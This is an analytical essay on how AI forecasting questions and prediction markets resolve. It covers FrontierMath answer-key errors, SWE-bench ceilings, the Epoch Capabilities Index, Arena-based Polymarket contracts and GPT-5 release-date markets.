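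Questions for 2026 cover harder material. Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* was about how many problems on a list of unsolved research problems would count as solved by AI on 1 May 2026. It resolved to "1 or fewer". The 118 forecasters had given that answer about 63%, with 29.3% on exactly two and 8.1% on more than two. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* covers the end of 2026, and its rules allow an updated version of the test if the difficulty is comparable. Traders put the median score between 60% and 70% and gave a 13% chance to scores of 80% or more.

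Some traders in 2026 relied on poor information. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 45% that spring when an automated trader bet on No, giving as its reason that the best score was about 29%, although AI Digest's figure for the end of 2025 was already 40.7%. It also misread Epoch's 57%, which was the share of problems that at least one model had solved, as the share whose answers current systems could verify. It bet only 20 mana, but the market had just 60 traders. In Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, at 34%, somebody was again asking whether a developer's figure or Epoch's would decide the question.

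### Higher scores without larger training runs

Developers have several ways to raise a score without a larger training run.

Better post-training is one reason a benchmark score can rise. OpenAI attributed its Olympiad result to advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time, and didn't mention a larger pre-training run. Part of the gain could still come from scaling, since reinforcement learning also uses training compute.

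Computation at answer time is easier to separate. The Olympiad model worked for hours, while OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had worked for seconds. In the independent evaluation of public models, each model generated 32 solutions to a problem and compared them in pairs until one was left. Epoch notes that this used 10 to 100 times as much computation as a single answer and, according to the evaluators, raised performance significantly. The models did not have to be retrained, so a developer that can pay for the extra computation can sometimes reach a benchmark threshold with a model it already has.

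Tools and human help can also raise a score. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, imagined a human team whose leader rewrites the problems, allows textbooks and computer algebra, offers hints, submits only the best solution and withdraws quietly if none is good. Students who would struggle to win bronze under the normal rules might then win gold reliably. Tao declined to comment on any AI result whose developer hadn't disclosed the method beforehand. The post replies that most people would score zero even with nearly all of this help. This is true and supports the achievement, but it doesn't show that one year's model can be fairly compared with the next.

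Contamination raises scores without any gain in ability. If the problems or their solutions are in the training data, the model may only have to reproduce memorized answers. Sarma and colleagues report documented cases across widely used benchmarks. The Olympiad is fairly safe because its problems are new each year, but only for systems finished before the contest.

These routes weaken a Yes as evidence of continued scaling, as a rough calculation shows. If three of them (post-training, answer-time computation and tools) each have an independent 30% chance of lifting some model over a threshold, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, even if larger training runs have stopped helping. If larger runs do help, adding a fourth route with a 40% chance, the total is 1 − 0.7³ × 0.6, or about 79%. The likelihood ratio of a Yes is therefore only 1.2, which raises a belief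 in continued scaling from 50% to 55%. A No is stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 0.6, which lowers the belief from 50% to 37.5%.

A rule that fixed the tools and the answer-time budget would remove two of the three alternative routes. In this example, the chance of a Yes would then be 30% without help from larger runs and 58% with it, a ratio of about 1.9. Few questions have such a rule, partly because developers report their best scores, whatever set-up produced them.

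In 2022, Christiano thought an AI winning Olympiad gold would be significant evidence that engineering effort and social factors, rather than slow and smooth scaling, set the pace of AI progress. Christiano planned to update less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems. In 2025, both winning models failed to solve the sixth problem.

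## What happens when a benchmark is corrected, saturated or retired

Benchmarks often change between the day a forecasting question opens and the day it closes, although rules on attempts, tools and testers depend on the test staying the same. Maintainers correct faulty problems, and some stop running a test. Scores also saturate, meaning that they bunch up near the maximum, and Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Many forecasting questions run longer than that.

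### Errors in the answer key

Since 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* has carried a notice that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were correct. A month later, Epoch released a second version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12, which left 338.

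Take a test of 100 problems, 20 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and a model that can solve 75% of the problems. It scores only 60%, because the grader rejects its correct answers to the faulty ones. In general,

score = (1 − e) × s,

where e is the share of problems with a wrong key and s the share that the model can solve. The highest attainable score here is 80%, unless a model happens to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. A question with an 85% threshold can then only resolve No.

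The errors also make lower thresholds harder to reach. To score 70% on this test, a model must solve 87.5% of the problems. If forecasters don't know about the errors and think the best model at the deadline is equally likely to solve any share of the problems from 60% to 100%, they would give a 75% chance of reaching the threshold, when the real chance is 31%.

If the maintainers correct the answer key halfway through the forecast period, the same model's score jumps from 60% to 75% and the question resolves Yes. At two points a month, that jump equals more than seven months of progress. Forecasters who suspected the errors would have had to predict corrections to the key as well as improvements in the models.

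FrontierMath's errors probably lowered models' scores by less than the 42% suggests. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of 50 problems had errors, and if every model had been marked wrong on all 19, none could have scored above 62%. But Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, about ten points more than before. The formula gives an old score of 78% if about 11% of the keys were wrong, which is close to the 10% that forecasters had allowed for in the question on 85%. The other errors may have left the final answer intact, or models may have given the answer the author intended.

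A ten-point difference is still enough to change how a market resolves. Traders in Manifold's Tier 4 market for 2026 had given a 13% chance to scores of 80% or more. Fable 5 scored below 80% on the old version and above it on the new one. The rules require the new version to be comparable in difficulty, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is, because the problems are about as hard for a mathematician as before but the marks are easier to get. Later models may pass 80% on both versions, in which case the resolver would not have to decide.

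Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also lists smaller changes made before the audit. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because they increasingly ran out, and reran a selection of recent strong models. In January 2026, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. On one, the grader had rejected correct answers from five models or settings, including GPT-5 Pro, so Epoch raised their scores. Each of the 48 private problems is worth about two percentage points. A question on the best score at the end of December could therefore have a different answer in early January than at the end of the month.

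### A ceiling that looks like a plateau

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug-fixing tasks, and automated tests check whether a model's fix works. OpenAI published it in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, explaining its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the dataset were limiting progress. It examined the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject working solutions. That is about 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that doesn't cheat can score at most about 83.6%.

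Score gains shrink near the top even on a test with no errors. The table shows a hypothetical model whose odds of solving a sound task triple at every step.

| Odds of solving a sound task | Score if all tests are sound | Score if 16.4% reject every solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 41.8% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 62.7% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 75.2% |
| 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 80.6% |
| 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 82.6% |

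The model improves by the same factor at each step, but its score on the faulty test rises by 21 points in the first step and by 2 in the last. The step from 75.2% to 80.6% closely resembles the six points gained during six months of slow progress in the real record. That gain is therefore compatible with a tripling of the odds, and its small size probably reflects the test's score ceiling rather than a scaling wall.

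Results on a harder test support this. According to Codesota's *SWE-bench*, models that scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A trader on Manifold had expected much slower progress on SWE-bench Pro. The trader bet No in a market on the top score on 1 January 2027, after noting that recent pairs of models were only 0.4 to 3.1 points apart. The market resolves from a leaderboard run by Scale AI, the company behind the test, and scores there may be lower than those developers report. But the leaderboard's top score in October 2025 was 43.6%, and gains of 0.4 to 3.1 points per model would not have brought any model near 80% by mid-2026.

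The record on SWE-bench Verified also passed 83.6%, with Codesota listing 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Even a model that solves every sound task must pass about a quarter of the faulty ones to reach that score. It could do so by guessing what a badly written test requires, or by reproducing the original programmers' fix from its training data. OpenAI also complained that models had trained on the solutions.

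This makes very high thresholds hard to interpret. In Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*, eight traders gave an 82% chance to 2026. A score of 95% requires passing about 70% of the faulty tasks as well as all the others. If the audit is right, reaching that score would be at least as much evidence of contamination as of programming ability.

### Tests that nobody runs any more

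The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which judges chatted with a person and a program and tried to tell them apart. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forecaster's analysis from 2023, notes that the last contest took place in 2019, without judges. Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* opened in 2021, two years after that contest. Its five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous in March 2025. "Annulled" would have been more accurate, since the prize had ended.

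A far more popular Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), remained usable after the prize ended because it only requires an equivalent test. The system must pass a conversation test equivalent to the Loebner silver medal, resolve ambiguous pronouns, score well on the SAT college entrance exam and play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In October 2025 the question had about 1,700 forecasters and a median forecast of 17 October 2027.

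Forecasters now have to reconstruct the rules for the silver medal from archived web pages. In the 2018 format, four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. A perfect imitation of a human would presumably fool each judge half the time, so it would fool at least two of the four, and win silver, in only 69% of contests.

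The forecaster's main objection was that the crowd underestimated how hard this test is. In 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024. Expert judges can keep probing any weak point they find, and the forecaster could hardly imagine a program withstanding that so soon. The question was still open more than a year after that date.

More recently, people have disagreed about whether the test has already happened. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thinks GPT-4.5 has met the Loebner criterion and only the Atari game remains open. Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) describes a study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a certain personality. The result is impressive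 but doesn't establish that the model would succeed in the Loebner finals. Mollick also credits three different models with the three tests, whereas the question requires one unified system.

SWE-bench Verified was only partly retired, since other developers kept reporting scores after OpenAI stopped. This still complicated a Manifold market on whether Claude Sonnet 5 would exceed 85% on the benchmark. One trader asked what would happen if a renamed version produced very different scores, and whether the market would resolve N/A or No if the test disappeared. According to an automated trader, the creator chose No.

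Under that rule, the price reflects both the chance that a model passes 85% and the chance that the benchmark survives. The automated trader put the risk of discontinuation at 10% to 15% and bought Yes at 36%. If the risk is 12.5%, that price implies a 41% chance of a model passing 85% if the benchmark survives. Traders could have ignored the risk if the question resolved N/A when the benchmark was discontinued.

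A developer that stops reporting scores can distort a comparison between companies even more. Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* counted only scores in the companies' own press releases, and it resolved to Anthropic. If OpenAI had stopped reporting a few months earlier than it did, it could not have won that market, however good its models were.

### Versions, successors and judges

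If a question's rules name a benchmark version, a correction can't suddenly change the score. But the question then relies on a version with known errors, and the maintainers may stop testing new models on it. The version label also has to be exact. For example, FrontierMath's first version went through several numbered revisions, so "version 1" would cover both the old token budget and the one ten times as large.

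Question writers can at least avoid benchmarks with known defects. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced Benchmark Reviews, an Epoch programme that audits benchmarks and classifies each as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. Such audits would have helped anyone who set a question's threshold at 85% or 95% without knowing the highest attainable score.

Naming a successor works when only the page has changed. In May 2025, after the source for an open question redesigned its site, Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, added a note specifying which leaderboard counted. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing* goes further by allowing an equivalent test if Longbets, a site for long-term wagers, no longer exists. If that is ambiguous, moderators may decide or the market may resolve N/A.

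An equivalent test may be good enough for a pass-or-fail question, but a percentage threshold can't simply be transferred to another test. In autumn 2025, the best models had already passed 70% on SWE-bench Verified but were still far below that on SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) switched its dashboard from Verified to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains, so a question on "the coding score shown on the dashboard" would have changed its meaning that day without anyone editing it. The replacement test may not last long either, since OpenAI has already audited SWE-bench Pro in a similar way.

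A judge can handle events that the rules don't cover, but forecasters then have to predict how the judge will decide. Under Metaculus (2023), disputes over weakly general AI go to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses in good faith. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied on agreement among unnamed "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because they considered such people biased. That concern is reasonable, since people in the industry often gain from announcing a milestone. Without names or a voting rule, it was also unclear whose agreement was needed. Metaculus' arrangement is better, but it depends on the author still being available when a dispute arises, which may be decades later.

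### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A question can use a composite of many benchmarks instead of a single one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so correcting or retiring one of them affects only a small part of the data.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects the tests:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

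where C is the model's capability, which is the index score, D the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores.

The tests can be compared because some models have been run on more than one of them. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one, both with a slope of 0.21. The formula then puts A's capability level with the easy test's difficulty and 14 points below the hard test's. If model B has been run only on the hard test and scored 50%, its capability is 14 points above A's. The formula also predicts that B would score 95% on the easy test, so B doesn't need to be run on it.

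Differences in slope help explain why some benchmarks saturate much faster than others. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI finds that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes about eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

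The index has no maximum, so it can't saturate the way a single test does. Its scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* says it may revisit these anchors. A model's score can also change without retesting when new results for other models arrive.

In November 2026 Epoch replaced its frequentist statistical method with a Bayesian one, which produces a probability distribution for each model's capability. Epoch publishes the mean and a 90% interval from each distribution. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, use the new method, for example, to give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

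A one-point difference can still matter to a market with narrow answer ranges. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses ranges of five points, and in April its traders' median was about 174. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, and the next range starts at 175. GPT-6 Astra's score had already risen from 166 in Epoch AI's *AI in math* in September to 169 in the November newsletter.

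The market's rules cover most of this. The question resolves on the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch has revised the method, rescaled the scores or changed the set of benchmarks. That set has grown from 37 in the market's description to 41. If the meaning of the scores changes, the resolver may adjust them or void the question, and the forecaster Eli Lifland has the final say. A question on the composite therefore still needs a judge, who will probably have less to decide than with a single benchmark.

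Faulty tests can still distort the index because its formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model approaches 100% on every benchmark. Wrong answer keys make that impossible, and a strong model held back by them looks weaker than it is. Epoch reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but it acknowledges that developers can still inflate a score by tuning the model for the benchmarks in the index.

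Epoch fits the index to scores alone, with no assumption about compute, so a question about scaling can relate the index to disclosed compute without being circular. One such question could be whether the first model with a disclosed training run above 10²⁷ FLOP will beat the previous record by at least ten points.

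## Markets on which company has the best model

Polymarket's recurring markets on the "best AI model" depend only on whose model ranks first, whereas benchmark threshold questions depend on whether a model reaches a particular score. The markets pay out according to Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on users' votes. Researchers at UC Berkeley started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, the name Polymarket's rules still use. It got its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), then became a company called LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026.

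### From votes to a rating

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena then looks for the ratings that best fit all the votes together. At first it used Elo, the system known from chess, and adjusted ratings after each vote. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), it switched to the Bradley-Terry model because that gave much more stable ratings. On Arena's scale, the model is

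P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the best-fitting gap is about 70 points. If B also beats C in 60 of 100, A should be about 140 points above C and beat it 69% of the time, even if A and C have never met.

A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, but the gaps between the top models are much smaller. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1522, Meta's Muse Wonder with 1511 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 1507. Carbon's expected win rate was therefore 50.6% against Argon and 52.7% against Opus 5.5.

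Voters also tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. Arena's style control setting corrects for this by adding the differences in length and formatting to the formula and estimating their effect along with the ratings. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 55% of the votes for that reason alone. It leads by 35 points without style control, and turning the setting on removes that lead. Arena turns style control on by default, but Polymarket's main markets use the ranking without it, so they may resolve to a different company from the one visitors first see at the top of Arena's page.

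### Score in 2025, rank in 2026

The table compares the rules of two Polymarket contracts, one from 2025 (*Which company has best AI model end of October?*, as displayed on Accrue) and one from 2026 (*Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, as displayed on Struct).

| | 2025 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Check time | Noon Eastern Time on the last day | The same |
| Ranking | Text, style control off | The same |
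| Winner | Company whose model has the highest score | Company whose model has the best rank |
| First tiebreak | Alphabetical order of company names | Higher score, including unrounded values |
| Last tiebreak | None needed | Alphabetical order of company names |
| Site down at the check | First check after it returns, or another source if it never does | The same |

Suppose xAI's best model has 1500.4 points and Google's has 1499.6, and the page displays both as 1500. Someone who applies the 2025 rules to the displayed scores would see a tie and resolve the market to Google, which comes first alphabetically. Under the 2026 rules, xAI wins because its model ranks first and Google's second. Arena has given every model a unique rank in order of score since November 2025.

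Except in rounding ties like this one, markets under the two sets of rules should resolve to the same company. Arena's older ranks allowed ties between models whose confidence intervals overlapped, but the model with the highest score always shared first place and would have won under the 2026 tiebreak.

Individual contracts can still have outdated wording, though. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* shows a contract in the June 2026 market with the old rule on scores, while the page for the whole market orders models by rank. In the example above, the two rules would give different winners, and Polymarket's dispute process would have to choose between them.

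The check time matters more often, because a model doesn't count if it is released after the check or if Arena has not yet listed it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a listing, and the model must be available to the public or about to be, so a company's strongest internal model doesn't count. Arena also removes models that don't stay accessible for 30 days after launch. Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 because of US export controls three days after announcing it in June 2026, and restored it on 1 July. Traders in the end-of-June market had to consider whether Arena would keep a suspended model on the list.

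### Prices and results

| Market | Date of the figures | Price or result |
|---|---|---|
| End of January 2025 | 3 January | Google 83%, OpenAI 13% |
| End of October 2025 | 31 October | Google won |
| End of December 2025, style control on | 31 December | Google won |
| End of June 2026 | Before the check | Anthropic 87% |
| End of October 2026 | 13 October | Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5%, OpenAI under 1% |
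| End of December 2026 | Late July | Google 12%, OpenAI 9%, xAI 3% |

The first prices come from Mousterou (2025), and the October 2026 prices come from 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*. Arena had listed Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, so traders in mid-October already knew its score. They were still uncertain mostly about what other companies would release in the next two and a half weeks. Meta's price had just risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after the company launched Muse Wonder.

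The best-known swing came in August 2025. OpenAI was the favourite to have the best model at the end of the month until it released GPT-5 on 7 August, when its price collapsed and Google became the favourite. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that GPT-5 joined the text ranking the same day, so traders soon had a score to trade on. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* shows that the market resolved on scores with style control off, so leading the default ranking would not have been enough. The fall in OpenAI's price suggested that its position relative to Google was weaker than traders had expected, but it was hardly evidence of a scaling wall, since GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

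These markets have high trading volumes for AI questions. The October 2025 market had $4.7 million, and Struct shows $5 million and 7,380 traders for June 2026. The June version with style control on had $1 million, and a market on which company would come second had $352,000. The December 2025 market with style control on, from Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, had $2.4 million.

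Trading volume is a poor guide to how much thought went into a price. In the October 2025 market, the Microsoft contract had $1.1 million of volume, while the contract on Google, the winner, had only $417,000. In the December market, the Mistral contract had more than three times the volume of the Google contract. Much of the trading in the Microsoft and Mistral contracts was probably in shares that were nearly certain to pay nothing, or in the opposite shares, which sold for almost a dollar.

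Markets with distant deadlines can have almost no trading. In late July 2026, the contract on Google for the end of December had $1,400 of volume and OpenAI's had $194, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model*. Contracts on two placeholders, "Company B" and "Company D", each stood at 50 cents, though obviously nobody believed each had an even chance. Celtic (2026), in *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026*, reported $8.7 million of trading on the year's best AI in mid-August, with Claude in the lead, but that figure probably comes from another platform or combines several markets.

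### Kalshi's coding contract

Kalshi, another prediction market, has a contract that uses a benchmark instead of votes to decide the winner. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), it pays on the company whose model has the highest LiveBench coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026, and later revisions don't count. The average combines tasks in writing and completing code. LiveBench regularly rewrites its problems so that models can't rely on memorised answers.

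In late August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. Traders were bidding almost 60 cents for Anthropic. A panel of eight forecasters disagreed with the traders, giving Anthropic a median probability of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought the biggest potential change would be a GPT-5.6 model in Codex, OpenAI's programming line.

Kalshi lists nine companies, and if any other company wins, all nine contracts pay nothing. The panel gave this a 9.5% chance. If that is right, fair prices for the nine add up to 90.5 cents rather than a dollar. A trader who buys one share of each for 95 cents should then expect to lose 4.5 cents, though the trade may look like a guaranteed profit of 5 cents. Polymarket avoids this problem with a contract on "another company".

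The risk was plausible. Smaug-Agentic from Abacus.AI, which Kalshi didn't list, was in fifth place with a score of 82.47. Abacus.AI had made it by fine-tuning Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scored 81.45. So a company could win this contract by improving another company's model, without doing a large training run of its own.

### Private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that developers can lift their rank by testing many variants of a model on Arena in private and releasing only the best. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Every measured rating contains some luck because it rests on a limited number of votes. If a developer picks the highest of N measured ratings, then

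E[max(R̂₁, …, R̂_N)] > E[R̂_k],

where R̂_k is the measured rating of any one variant. This holds even if all the variants are equally good. With a standard error of 5 points, for example, the best of 27 identical variants looks about 10 points better than it is, and the best of 50 about 11.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069 points, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

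Arena replies that the first result is ordinary statistical noise, since the confidence intervals of the two copies overlap. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting that noise. Arena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, which can't both be right for the same simulation. Arena points out that such figures depend on how much the researchers let the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

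Arena says that any developer may test as many variants as it has capacity for, and that helping developers find the version people prefer is a good thing. For users, it may well be. For a question about scaling, though, a gain from choosing among variants is another way to improve a rank without a larger training run. (Neither side is disinterested. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies at the top, and Arena sells evaluations to AI developers.)

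The private versions can also differ from the released ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena's leaderboard in April 2025 with a version customised to please voters. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). It now requires developers who list a model before its public release to confirm that the listed and released versions are identical.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, but Polymarket's rules don't exclude preliminary scores. If the early votes stay in the average, an 11-point boost after 3,000 votes falls to about 3 points after another 9,000. But a company that releases its model a few days before Polymarket checks the ranking may still have most of the boost. In the November 2026 ranking, 11 points would have closed most of the gap between Meta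 and Google.

### Somebody always comes first

Some company leads the ranking whether models improve quickly or not at all. Google's 70% in October 2026 was the chance that voters would prefer its best model to every other company's at noon on a certain day. That chance would be much the same whether scaling continues or hits a wall. Suppose a forecaster considers these two outcomes equally likely, and gives Google a 40% chance of leading next year if scaling continues and 38% if it hits a wall. Learning whether Google leads would then give the forecaster, on average, about 0.0003 bits of information about scaling.

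Frequent changes of leader are also weak evidence about AI scaling. They can happen because companies keep overtaking each other with much better models, or because several models are stuck at the same level and small fluctuations decide the order.

A market on how much the leader's score rises in a year would be more informative. It could resolve Yes if the leader on 31 December 2027 is at least 50 points above the model that led a year earlier, which corresponds to a 57% win rate against that model. If the chance of a Yes is 70% if scaling continues and 30% if it hits a wall, the answer provides about 0.12 bits of information on average, nearly 400 times as much as the question about Google.

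Both ratings would have to come from the same day's ranking, because Arena sometimes changes its method. The formula depends only on the gap between two models' ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not affect the result. In May 2026, for instance, Arena began counting votes from a different part of its site and warned that scores might shift slightly. Polymarket has also offered contracts on the score of a single new model. In June 2026, according to Struct, traders were almost certain that the next Claude Mythos model would enter the ranking with at least 1530 points but less than 1540. The leader in November had 1526, but the two figures may come from different versions of the ranking, so the difference between them may not measure progress in AI.

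A small gain could also mean that the voters' prompts had become too easy. If two models both answer a simple question perfectly, people will split their votes about evenly, even if one model is much better at hard problems. Arena ranks models separately on expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total and distinguish models more sharply. The forecasting question should probably use that ranking, with style control on if Arena offers it there. Like a question on benchmark scores, it would still need a companion question on training compute.

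## Questions on when the next model will be released

For several years, forecasters could also use release dates to infer growth in training compute, because each whole-number step in OpenAI's GPT series had meant roughly 100 times as much compute. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so asking when GPT-5 would come out was close to asking when OpenAI would finish a training run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An early release would suggest that compute was growing quickly, and a long wait could mean that money or chips were short or that returns were diminishing.

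A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so the time between two releases implies a growth rate. The table's dates up to GPT-5 come from *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026), an article on a betting site.

| Model | Release | Months since the previous number | Implied doubling time of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 16 | 2.4 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33 | 5.0 months |
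| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | 4.4 months |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 13 | 2.0 months |

The figure for GPT-4 is close to the 5.2-month doubling time that Epoch AI finds for frontier language models. The figure for GPT-5 suggests slightly faster growth, although OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. The figure for GPT-6 is implausible, because two 100-fold increases over GPT-4 would have required about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 400 times the largest training run on Epoch's list that month.

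OpenAI had started to choose a model's version number separately from the size of its training run. Before GPT-5 came out, chief executive Sam Altman described it as a system that would integrate much of the company's technology, including the reasoning model o3. That could have meant a model a hundred times larger that calls on o3 when needed, or a new label on a bundle of existing models. A question about the release date would resolve the same way in either case.

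### Forecasts for GPT-5

The question with the most forecasters was *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), which opened on Metaculus on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. About 1,200 people took part, and their last median forecast was 14 August 2025. OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August. Another question, *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024), had 113 forecasters, whose last median forecast was 12 August.

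Errors of seven and five days are almost no evidence of forecasting skill, because forecasters could revise until the launch, and any sensible median for an unreleased model lies in the future. A crowd that had predicted every week for two years that GPT-5 would come out the following week would have finished with the same small error.

Forecasts from fixed earlier dates are a real test, and Manifold's traders did much worse on them. In May 2024 they gave a 68% chance that GPT-5 would come out that year. The probability fell to 50% on the day OpenAI said it had recently begun training its next frontier model, and GPT-5 did not come out in 2024. In April 2025, traders in Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* put 69% on April through July and only 10% on August, when it came out. About a month earlier, one trader's order for May had filled at 60%. The forecasts became good only in July,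 when traders in Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* gave 24% to a release before August and 75% to one before September.

These dates were too early, whereas forecasters of benchmark scores had mostly expected too little progress. Both errors are possible because a release depends on a company's plans as well as on technical progress. In the 2024 Manifold market *In what month will OpenAI broadly release the model*, one trader expected GPT-5 late that year because Google and Anthropic had new models on the way, and another wondered whether the high price for November reflected an OpenAI event. A third sold a position of 1,609 mana on July to bet on Slovenia in a football match, and said the next trader could profit by correcting the price.

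Close to the launch, the questions became so narrow that their answers could provide little evidence about scaling. Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) resolved No, and GPT-5 came out a week after that date. Polymarket ran contracts on the exact launch day. One of them drew $130,000 of trading from 359 people, according to Struct. A trader in that market paid about $4,290 for No shares that could earn a profit of about $9.

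### What counts as GPT-5

Altman had said that OpenAI might not use the name GPT-5, so question writers needed a rule for a model released under another name, and the rules they wrote differed considerably from one another.

Polymarket counted a product named GPT-5, or one "recognized as a successor to GPT-4" in the way that GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3. It did not count anything labelled GPT-4.5. In Manifold's "expected to be called GPT-5" markets, the anticipated model counted even under another name, provided that OpenAI made clear it was the same one. In the exact-month market, a flagship with a different name counted only if OpenAI had clearly given up on ever releasing a GPT-5. In a market on an abandoned training run, "GPT-5" meant a scaled-up GPT-4.

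The table applies each rule to four OpenAI models. GPT-4.5, codenamed Orion, came out in February 2025, and Altman called it giant and expensive.

| Rule | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name GPT-5 only | No | No | No | Yes |
| The name, or a recognised successor to GPT-4 | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| The model expected to be called GPT-5 | No, because OpenAI never said it was that model | No | No | Yes |
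| Any flagship, if no GPT-5 will ever come | No | Only if OpenAI had dropped the name | Only if OpenAI had dropped the name | Yes |
| A scaled-up GPT-4 | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful |

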